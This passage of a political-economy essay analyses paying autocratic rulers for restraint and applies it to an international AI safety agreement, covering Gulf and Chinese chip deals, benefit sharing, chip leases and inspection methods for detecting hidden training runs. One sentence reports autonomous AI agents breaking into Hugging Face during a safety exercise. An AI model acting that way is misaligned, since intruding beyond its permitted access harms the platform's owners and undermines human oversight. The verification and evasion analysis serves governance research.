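A government can profit from a danger it controls, as did the factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23. On a visit to Rome in August 2010, Muammar Gaddafi said the European Union should pay Libya at least 5 billion euros a year to stop African migrants from crossing the Mediterranean. He warned that millions more wanted to come.

Gaddafi had already shown that he could help close the sea route to Italy. In a 2008 treaty, Italy promised Libya 5 billion dollars over 20 years, officially as compensation for colonial rule, and the two countries agreed to work together against illegal migration. Arrivals in Italy by sea fell from about 37,000 in 2008 to under 10,000 in 2009. The EU offered him only 50 million euros over three years. In 2011, while NATO was bombing his forces, tens of thousands of people reached Italy from Libya. Some said soldiers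 had forced them onto the boats, although many were fleeing the war.

Gaddafi had some control over how many people left Libya's coast, though he did not create the poverty and conflict that drove them north. A ruler in that position profits from keeping the problem going, because the payments would stop if he solved it for good.

Bård Harstad's *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016) models a similar problem, in which an owner is tempted to use up something, such as a tropical forest, that a buyer would rather preserve. The buyer has no reason to pay while the owner is conserving the forest anyway, but the owner conserves it only if he expects the buyer to pay. Each therefore waits for the other, and in any given year the buyer might pay or the owner might start cutting.

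A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a ruler could earn 100 million dollars by cutting down a forest that is worth 1 billion to a foreign government. Permanent protection would cost the government 300 million, and both sides value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The ruler is willing to wait if he sees at least a 5.6% chance each year that the government will pay. The government is willing to pay if it sees at least a 4.1% chance each year that he would otherwise cut down the forest. If the government pays and the ruler cuts with these probabilities each year, the forest has about a 41% chance of disappearing before anyone pays for it.

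Now suppose the forest is worth 2 billion dollars and the price doubles too. Because the possible payment is larger, the ruler will wait even if the chance of being paid each year is only 2.2%, so the buyer can put off paying for longer. The chance of losing the forest rises to 64%. Harstad also concludes that conservation can become less likely as it becomes more valuable. Having several interested buyers makes destruction more likely too, probably because each hopes that another will pay.

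Harstad finds that leasing works better than buying if conservation is worth relatively little to the buyer, the owner gains a lot from using the forest, and protecting the forest would be expensive for the buyer. Protecting something on another government's territory is usually expensive, which is an argument for yearly payments.

These threats don't always work. The ruler in the example gains 100 million dollars from cutting. If carrying out the threat would cost him money instead, he would have no immediate reason to do it and the payer could safely refuse, though he might still do it once to make his next threat more convincing. A payer can also refuse if it can block the danger itself for less than the ruler's price.

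A ruler may create a new danger as an investment, hoping to be paid to end it. If he expects to sell a threatening programme for 300 million dollars and it costs 50 million to set up, any chance of payment above one in six is enough for him to start it. Each publicised payment can make other rulers more optimistic about their own chances. A payer can weaken this incentive by refusing to buy out anything that began after a fixed date, as the Multilateral Fund did with CFC plants. Preventing rulers from exaggerating a danger is harder, because the payer must be able to inspect what they claim to have.

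### When another government bids

Most of the models so far have one donor. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied deals with several donors in *Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals* (2016). As the title suggests, donors can bid against each other or pay for a concession together. The earlier worked example can illustrate both cases, although it is much simpler than a full model.

The ruler with 1,000 supporters needed at least 2.1 million dollars for his concession, and the donor valued it at 10 million. Suppose a rival patron would pay him up to 4 million dollars not to make it. The donor now has to cover both the 2.1 million and the 4 million he would be giving up, so the price rises to 6.1 million. The deal still goes ahead because this is less than the 10 million the concession is worth to the donor.

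If the rival would pay up to 9 million, the price would be 11.1 million, which is more than the concession is worth to the donor. The rival can then keep the ruler on its side by paying him a little over 7.9 million to leave his policy as it was. In general, the deal ends if the rival is willing to pay more than V − c, where V is the concession's value to the donor and c is the ruler's minimum price without a rival.

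A rival that wants something else, such as a mining contract, can raise the price of the deal without ending it, by making the ruler's supporters richer. If its money raised their incomes by half, the minimum price would also rise by half.

Two donors that want the same concession may fail to buy it. If the price is 2.1 million dollars and each values the concession at 1.5 million, neither will pay alone, though both would gain by splitting the price. If one values it at 6 million and the other at 4 million, either could pay alone, but each has reason to wait for the other. *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*, a University of Illinois paper, models how donors react to one another to explain why they commit too much to some countries and too little to others. It also offers reasons why efforts to coordinate donors keep disappointing.

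### How American aid responds to Chinese finance

The United States and China are now the obvious rival patrons, but researchers disagree about how directly they compete. In *Contesting Influence* (2026), Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro studied aid commitments from 2000 to 2019 and found that a 10% increase in Chinese aid to a country raises American aid to it by about 3.3%.

A famine or an earthquake could attract money from both China and the United States, so simply comparing their aid would be misleading. Caiazzo and his co-authors therefore looked for changes in Chinese aid unrelated to the recipient's needs. When China produces more steel, cement and similar materials than usual, it tends to finance more construction abroad, especially in countries that side with it over Taiwan. The researchers used this pattern to predict Chinese aid and measured how American aid changed in response.

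The response was stronger in countries with close political or commercial ties to the United States, and in years when the United States and China disagreed more. Both patterns suggest rivalry, although Caiazzo and colleagues accept that shared interests could explain part of the result. The method relies mostly on countries whose recognition of Taiwan was contested or changed during the period. China has an unusually strong reason to buy influence in those countries, so the response may be weaker elsewhere.

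*Racing for Influence* finds nearly the opposite. The United States and China each tend to cut aid to countries that receive more from the other. In democracies, however, both may increase aid at the same time, especially after a change of government, because each has a chance to win over the new governing coalition.

*Strategic Foreign Aid*, a preliminary draft by Gibilisco, Kenkel and colleagues (2025), suggests that much aid has nothing to do with the rivalry between the United States and China. They estimated how much each donor values giving aid for its own sake and how much it values gaining influence at the other's expense. In just over half of the American cases and more than three-quarters of the Chinese ones, the rival's aid made no difference to how much the donor gave. Where it did, the United States was much more likely to raise its aid than to cut it in response to a hypothetical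 10% increase from China. China was slightly more likely to cut its aid when the United States gave more. Competition was strongest in countries that hold elections for their executive.

These studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Two find the strongest competition around elections or changes of government, which implies that a secure autocrat may attract fewer competing offers than a new democratic government. If one patron already has his allegiance, the other may prefer to spend its money elsewhere. This is the case in the worked example where the rival ends the deal. A donor that expects to lose may never make an offer.

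None of the three studies measured the price of a particular concession. When American aid rises after Chinese aid does, the United States could be paying more for the same concession or buying additional ones. The data in *Contesting Influence* also end in 2019, six years before the United States closed its main aid agency, so they are a poor guide to how much it would offer now.

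## Which autocracies would an AI safety agreement need, and what would they charge?

No international agreement yet limits how powerful AI systems may become. If governments negotiated one, they would need China to join, since it develops some of the world's most capable AI models, and probably also several Gulf monarchies that are building very large data centres. They would also have to stop companies from moving banned work to countries that had not joined.

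### What an agreement might require

Such an agreement could include any of these duties:

- Limits on training: governments would ban or license the creation of AI models that use more than a certain amount of computation.
- Reporting of computing power: each government would declare where its large groups of AI chips are, who owns them and who rents them.
- Inspections: foreign or international inspectors would check these declarations at data centres.
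- Notice of incidents: a government would warn the others when an AI system escaped control or caused serious harm.

The amount of computation determines which places inspectors would have to watch. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. With N chips, training would take

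10^26 / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

That is about 29 days with 100,000 chips but more than ten years with 750. An agreement could therefore start with the largest sites, although better training methods would gradually make smaller ones matter too.

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, but it is much harder to tell from outside what its chips are computing. A training limit would therefore need inspections or trustworthy records. Incident reporting depends even more on the ruler's goodwill, since he may be the only one who knows something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the American broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one government warns the other.

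### Hosts, developers and shelters

The table sorts some of the relevant autocracies by role. The coalition scores apply the four conditions of the original index in *The Logic of Political Survival* to each country's institutions. Incomes are rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| State | Role | Coalition size (0 to 1) | Income per person | What restraint could cost the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
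| United Arab Emirates | Host | 0.25 | $50,000 | Growth of an AI company that his brother chairs |
| Saudi Arabia | Host | 0.25 | $35,000 | Part of his plan to rely less on oil |
| Qatar | Host | 0.25 | $75,000 | Growth of a new state AI company |
| China | Developer | 0.5 | $13,000 | Economic and military power compared with the United States |
| Russia | Possible shelter | 0.5 or 0.75 | $15,000 | Fees and favours from companies or governments evading the limits |

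China scores higher on the index than the monarchies because its highest office is open to people outside one family, but this does not mean that Xi Jinping needs more supporters than an emir does. Russia's score depends on whether its presidential elections count as contested, which also shows how rough the index is.

Paying the Gulf monarchs in cash would be expensive because they are rich, and the price of a concession rises with what a ruler's supporters already receive. Abu Dhabi, the emirate that dominates the UAE, controls investment funds worth well over a trillion dollars. A foreign government would do better to offer Abu Dhabi's rulers something they cannot easily buy elsewhere, which since 2023 has meant advanced American chips.

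### States that could shelter evaders

A company trying to escape a training limit would need a country with enough electricity, enough chips and a government willing to ignore the violation. The illegal chip trade suggests where it might go. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped send restricted Nvidia chips to China. *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick*, an opinion article by Frankel, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate bought an estimated $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between mid-2024 and 2026.

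Companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on a data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres linked into a single system count as one, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. Exporters must also find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers.

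The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so the risk of evasion is not confined to autocracies.

Paying governments one by one to refuse to host forbidden AI training would probably fail. Suppose that 20 governments could host it and that a payment has an independent 95% chance of persuading each one to refuse. The chance that all 20 refuse is only 36%. A company trying to evade the agreement could also outbid the payer. If it expected to earn 10 billion dollars from a forbidden model, it could offer a poor country's ruler far more than most donors would.

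Controlling the chips looks cheaper, because so few companies make the best ones and a ruler without them has little to offer AI developers who want to avoid the agreement. That advantage would shrink if China began exporting comparable chips, which makes China's participation more important.

### The Emirates choose American technology

G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, used to work with both Chinese and American suppliers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Permission for G42 to buy chips is therefore close to a private good, even if the wider Emirati economy also benefits.

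American officials and members of Congress worried that China could obtain American technology through G42. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. Early in 2024 the company's investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies, reportedly including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

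In April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft reported that by November 2025 it had brought computing power equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE, and had permission to bring in the equivalent of 60,400 more.

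In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a much larger expansion. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, Reuters reported. The Emiratis promised to invest in American data centres as well as their own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. If a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, 35,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in roughly a month.

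In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of close American allies. The Emirati company G42 and its cloud company, Core42, no longer need a licence to buy advanced AI chips, but most other Emirati companies still need one for the best chips. The UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the international export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

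This access expires in April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 obtain a renewal or "become U.S. companies", according to the rule quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming a U.S. company would involve. *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), an article from the Middle Eastern business news service EnterpriseAM, suggests that it could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority of the shares. Under full American ownership, the Emirati rulers would lose control of their most prominent technology company, and G42 could less credibly promise foreign customers that their data is beyond the reach of American law.

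### Who bought what from whom?

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Bureau justified the July rule by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its role in the war against Iran, its efforts to enforce export controls, and trade, but not any limit on AI training.

The United States obtained a break with Chinese suppliers, help in a war and promises of investment from the UAE, which obtained chips in return. In cash terms, the autocracy was paying the democracy, because the UAE has pledged to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States, while permission to buy chips cost the American treasury nothing.

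Some of the money also went to the American president's family business. An Abu Dhabi company took a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Democratic members of Congress have asked whether the investment influenced the chip approvals. Nobody has established that it did, but the question matters for the theory, which assumes that a democratic leader buys concessions mainly to please a large number of voters.

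The most relevant promise the United States obtained was to keep chips from reaching China. A safety agreement would need the same promise, because inspectors cannot check missing chips. An American export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to stop smuggling. But there is little public evidence of how well these safeguards work or how many chips G42 has received. The evidence that G42 has moved away from Chinese hardware also comes largely from G42 itself, and other Emirati state funds still invest in China.

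The case is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to reward rulers for restraint, because a very small ruling group gave up a supplier it had wanted to keep in exchange for something other than cash. The April 2027 deadline also lets the United States withhold future access if the UAE breaks its promises, which it could not do with Eswatini after paying in full. But the same deadline lets the United States ask for more after the UAE has already complied.

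The United States rewarded the UAE by helping it build more computing power, whereas a safety agreement might require it to use less. The Emiratis' demands would depend on the form of the limit. Many of the chips in the UAE will run existing models for customers rather than train new ones. If an agreement limited only the largest training runs, the rulers would lose little and might accept continued access to chips in return. A limit on the total number of chips would threaten the whole project, so they would demand much more.

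The Emiratis might also ask for military protection, since strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, during the war with Iran. The Emiratis have some bargaining power because their funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading American AI developers.

Other Gulf states have similar ambitions. On 23 November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies, and the rest to Qatar's state AI company. American ownership could make inspections easier, because the United States can impose rules on its own companies without paying a foreign ruler. But each approval leaves the United States with less to bargain with, unless it can credibly threaten to cut off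 future supplies or repairs.

### A trillion-dollar temptation

China's restraint would be far more valuable and probably far more expensive, because a limit on advanced AI could weaken its armed forces and leading companies, and those losses would fall partly on people Xi needs. Selectorate theory predicts a low price, because Xi can easily replace his supporters. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, but only about 200 are full members of its Central Committee, and nobody knows how many of those Xi depends on.

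Suppose that secretly training a forbidden system would be worth $1 trillion to China's leaders, or about 5% of the country's annual output. Under the earlier example's assumptions about patience, survival and a 50% chance of detection, the compliance condition would require about $216 billion a year, even if the payer were certain to keep paying. That is slightly more than the members of the OECD's aid committee together gave to developing countries in 2024.

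As in the earlier example, the price would be several times higher if the payer were unreliable or the temptation recurred every year. Better inspections that raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90% would lower the price by 96 billion dollars a year, so they would be worth funding at up to that amount annually.

The trillion dollars is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. But it shows why an ordinary aid-for-policy deal is a poor model for China. No American president is likely to ask Congress to send a rival hundreds of billions of dollars that it could spend on its army.

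### Chip sales to China

Chips would be an easier incentive to arrange, and the United States already sells some to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading chip, and said the American government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the rules for reviewing these sales. Washington did not ask Beijing to limit its AI development in return for the chips.

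By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 AI chips for Chinese companies, out of the 3.4 million that American sellers had asked to export, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 of Nvidia's H200s. Far fewer may have arrived, because approval does not mean that a company ordered the chips or that Nvidia shipped them. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these products to China.

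Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies seem keener. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the conditions Washington planned to place on the sales, Khaleej Times reported on 4 December in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If Bessent is right, access to these chips may be worth much less as a payment to China's leaders than to its technology companies, because the leaders would rather not depend on a supplier their main rival controls.

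Business figures close to Trump argue that selling chips to China reduces its incentive to make its own, while opponents in Congress and the administration want to deny China the chips that power the best models, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). Whichever side is right, chips would be an awkward reward for restraint because they would also increase China's ability to cheat on an agreement.

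The November rule on data centres abroad moved policy the other way. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the government then extended a pause on restricting exports of three critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In the same week as the rule, Trump suggested that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He attached no safety condition to that either. A ruler deciding whether to keep a long-term bargain would have trouble predicting what the United States would let him buy.

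### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September they agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

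The need for such a channel had become less hypothetical in July, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

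By 12 November the governments were still developing the channel, and they also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen a week later, Bessent said, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

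Neither leader appears to have paid the other for any of this. That is only weak evidence about price, because warning another government about an accident can help both sides and requires little of them compared with limiting training. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries can support now.

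### Would China accept limits without payment?

Paying China's leaders to accept some limits on AI would be wasteful if they already want those limits. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). In July he had called for shared international rules and technical standards.

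He has selfish reasons to mean it. An AI system that escaped human control would escape the Communist Party's control too, and even a ruler who cares only about his closest supporters would lose from that. Suppose China's leaders thought a secret project worth $1 trillion carried a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost them $10 trillion. Their expected gain from cheating would fall to $500 billion, and the payment needed to deter them would fall from $216 billion to $108 billion a year. If they thought the chance was 10%, they would expect to gain nothing from cheating and would not need to be paid.

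This argument works only if the danger to China's leaders comes mainly from their own AI system. If they expected an American company to cause the same disaster, holding back would protect them much less. The argument also applies only to limits that address a danger they believe in. They could want AI under human control and still see no reason to stop training larger models or let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

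Speeches are poor evidence of whether China would accept a limit, since Xi gives up nothing by calling for coordination and it makes Trump look reckless. China could also hide its willingness to accept a limit so that it is paid to do so, as recipients do in Luongo's model of aid bargaining. Accepting inspections at a few large civilian data centres would be much better evidence, because it would expose information that China would otherwise keep secret.

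### Would the United States pay?

The present American government does not seem to want the agreement it would be paying for. After the September summit Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the country was at least a year ahead of China and did not want to share its technology. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

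Trump's opposition may not be permanent. He has changed his position on China before, and Frankel argues that he regularly lets commercial deals override security. If so, he might trade chips for a safety promise if he came to see it as a good deal. Some members of Congress already want much stronger limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and her party gained seats in the November elections.

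Even a president who wanted an agreement would have to decide how much the United States would give up. If both countries stopped at their present levels, the United States would keep its lead, and China would want a large payment for accepting second place. If the limits let China catch up first, its leaders might sign for little or no money, but the United States would give up the lead that Trump says he wants to keep.

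## What could be offered for restraint in AI, and on what terms would it hold?

A state that only hosts data centres would probably ask for much less than China, and the payer could offer it chips, AI models, access to markets or military protection instead of cash. These options differ in how much a ruler who depends on a small coalition values them and in what the payer can do if he cheats.

### Three forms of benefit sharing

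Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of the gains from AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, describe three forms:

- resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and technical training;
- access to finished AI systems, through apps, subsidised prices or models that anyone can download;
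- money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

Most people who call for benefit sharing want to reduce poverty or give poorer countries more control over technology. But a leading AI country could also use it strategically, by offering benefits only to governments that join a safety agreement. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry might otherwise stay out. Sharing could also persuade a country that is behind to stop racing, because it would gain something even if it lost the race.

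Sharing AI technology with a lagging country can raise the price of its restraint, because the technology improves its chance of winning the race. Suppose the country has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100 billion dollars, and competing costs 15 billion. Racing is worth 5 billion to it on average, so an offer of 10 billion would persuade it to stop. If the leading country shared technology that raised that chance to 40%, racing would be worth 25 billion, and 10 billion would no longer be enough. Dennis and colleagues warn of this effect, which also appears in some formal models of AI competition.

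They also suggest that the United States could propose an AI agreement similar to Atoms for Peace, its 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. But that precedent is also a warning, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

Dennis and colleagues have five doubts about benefit sharing in general. AI may spread through ordinary trade anyway, so a ruler would have no reason to give up anything for it. Governments and companies may refuse to bear the cost or fail to keep their promises. Shared technology could help people misuse AI. Leading states may hold back the most valuable technology because of their rivalry. Those states could also use what they share to coerce the countries that depend on it.

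### Comparing the forms of payment

| Payment | Can the ruler pass it to supporters? | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it increase the danger? | Can the payer promise it credibly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Easily | Only future payments | Slightly, since it can buy chips | Poorly, if a legislature votes on it every year |
| Chips, sold | Through favoured companies | Only new chips and repairs | Yes | Well for chips already delivered |
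| Chips, leased | Through favoured companies | Quickly, if the payer can switch them off | Yes, but less | Less well, because withdrawal is easy |
| Access to models | To a limited extent | Quickly, unless the ruler has a copy | Depends on the model | Less well, because withdrawal is easy |
| Trade access | Through favoured exporters | Yes, at a cost to the payer's own companies | Slightly | Fairly well |
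| Security guarantee | No, but it can protect them | Yes | It may embolden the ruler | Poorly |

Money is the best offer for a ruler who relies on a small coalition, and Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients in general may prefer cash to goods of the same value.

Chips can also reward the ruler's own circle, as with G42, but they lose value quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that states cannot usefully stockpile the best chips, because they become outdated within months or years. A payer that sells chips therefore keeps some influence over a buyer who wants to stay competitive, but the buyer can still use the chips he already has to break the agreement.

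Access to models benefits more people. In early 2025, moderate use of one advanced model cost about 18 dollars a month, roughly 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Cheaper access would help many Ethiopians, but a ruler who depends on a few generals has little reason to make a concession for it. He may instead value access because advanced AI can help a government spy on its citizens. The payer could then make the AI industry safer while making the regime more repressive.

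Security guarantees address what many rulers fear most, but the histories of Libya and Iran give them reason to doubt such promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not overpower them if AI gave it the ability to do so. The United States could send costly signals, which a government with hostile plans would be less willing to send. It could also give "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make a later attack difficult or impossible. These steps would be more convincing than a written promise, but they would require the United States to give up some of its power.

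Being able to withdraw a payment makes the promise to pay less credible, because a payer that can switch off a ruler's chips when he cheats can also switch them off when he complies. The contract therefore has to make withdrawal easy after a violation and hard otherwise.

### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

Several proposals would make these benefits part of a general agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty covering models that take more than a set amount of computation to train. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make the developer pause. Members would also audit developers' security and management. The treaty would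 need both the United States and China to join.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss joint research, benefit sharing and trade as ways to attract members. They describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether each country enforces safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If the largest markets joined, all other countries would have a strong reason to seek certification without being paid. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way, although China and India refused to join until they were also offered financial help.

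Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that met an international agency's safety standards could import the most advanced chips. A country that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards. Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access. The United States has since eased chip access for the Emirati company G42 without requiring it to meet such standards, so it has less left to offer the Emirates.

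*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends that democracies form a coalition and admit foreign AI services to their markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. It argues that chip restrictions can only delay dangerous models, because better algorithms reduce the computing power such models need. Market access would keep its value for longer.

None of these proposals bases its rewards on how many people keep the recipient's ruler in power. Dennis and colleagues focus on countries with national income of $14,005 per person or less, which excludes the Gulf monarchies. They do worry that governments with weak institutions might misuse shared money. Belfield distinguishes allies from other states, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* considers democracy only when proposing who should form the coalition.

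Regime type could change which reward works. A trade ban that deprives the public of useful AI products may matter little to a ruler who depends on a small coalition, but he will take it much more seriously if it also stops his brother's company from selling computing time abroad.

The value of a reward also depends on the country's position in the AI race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that this gap could strongly affect each side's reasons for signing. A reward that satisfies a host state might therefore mean almost nothing to China.

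### Does benefit sharing create dependence?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing to concentrate power further in the United States and China. They point to medical research, in which poorer countries have provided genetic material but usually not received a fair share of the resulting products. These countries could come to rely on foreign AI systems and have little say over them. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its large market, should demand better terms.

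A leading state could also block a technology that would have spread through trade, then agree to lift the restriction in return for a concession.

Dependence is a real drawback, but some dependence makes a bargain enforceable. The payer can limit the harm by choosing what it threatens to withdraw. If hospitals depend on a foreign model and the payer cuts them off to punish a violation, patients suffer, and a ruler who relies on a small coalition may not care. Withdrawing chips from a company that enriches his supporters would put more pressure on him and do less harm to everyone else.

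The agreement could also limit the payer's reasons for ending a lease. If a lease could be ended only after an independent finding of a safety violation, the payer could not threaten to end it over oil prices or a UN vote. This would reduce the recipient's fear of coercion and make the promise more believable.

### A chip lease worth 300 million dollars a year

Suppose a host state agrees to ban the training of very powerful AI models. In return, a foreign government pays for leases on advanced chips, which are worth 300 million dollars a year to the ruler. He could gain 1 billion dollars by secretly letting a company train a banned model. As in the earlier examples, he values a dollar next year at 95 cents today and has a 95% chance of staying in office each year.

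The compliance condition gives the smallest payment that would keep him honest under different terms:

| Terms | Payment needed per year | Is the lease enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of detection, 80% chance each year that the donor keeps paying | $770 million | No |
| Better inspections raise detection to 90% | $428 million | No |
| Escrow also raises the donor's reliability to 95% | $185 million | Yes |
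| Same terms, but the chips double the gain from cheating | $370 million | No |

The deal needs both improvements. With escrow but only a 50% chance of detection, the ruler would still need 333 million dollars.

The ruler must also value the chip leases at close to their market price. If the payer spends 300 million dollars on leases but the ruler would prefer 180 million in cash, the bargain fails even on the best terms in the table. This could easily happen in a poor country with few engineers and an unreliable electricity supply. A ruler whose family controls an AI company might value the leases at more than they cost.

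### What inspectors could detect

If renting an H100 costs 2 dollars an hour, 300 million dollars a year pays for about 17,000 of them. A company using all of these chips at the efficiency assumed earlier would need about 170 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. An annual inspection might miss the whole run, but inspectors who came every three months would arrive during it.

A lower limit would be much harder to enforce. Proposed limits for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The same chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than two days, so inspectors would need continuous records.

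Missing chips are fairly easy to detect. Suppose the ruler moves 1,000 of the 17,000 chips to a secret site. Inspectors who looked for 12 randomly chosen chips would find at least one missing about half the time, and if they looked for 38, about 90% of the time. Belfield makes a similar point about smuggling, since anyone planning a large training run has to divert a lot of chips.

Misuse of chips that stay where they belong is harder to catch. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but it could also be serving ordinary users. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing, which protects the customer's secrets.

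*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor into each AI device to verify or restrict what the chip does. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had hidden a flaw in the processor. To address this, each side could supply its own, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An international body would also watch the factories and test finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand of all devices would give it a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

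Commercial chips already have security features, but Aarne and Petrie think most would not withstand a determined government. They expect a basic system could expand fairly quickly and a highly reliable one would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also stresses that a treaty's needs differ substantially from a national regulator's. A regulator can order a company to give it access, while treaty inspectors have to satisfy governments that distrust each other.

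Inspectors would also have to look for data centres that the host never declared. They could use satellite images, electricity records, customs data and financial intelligence. They could also demand access to suspicious sites, as the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can. A 90% chance of detecting a long training run seems plausible at a declared site, but nobody has shown that it is achievable at a hidden one.

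### Leases and instalments

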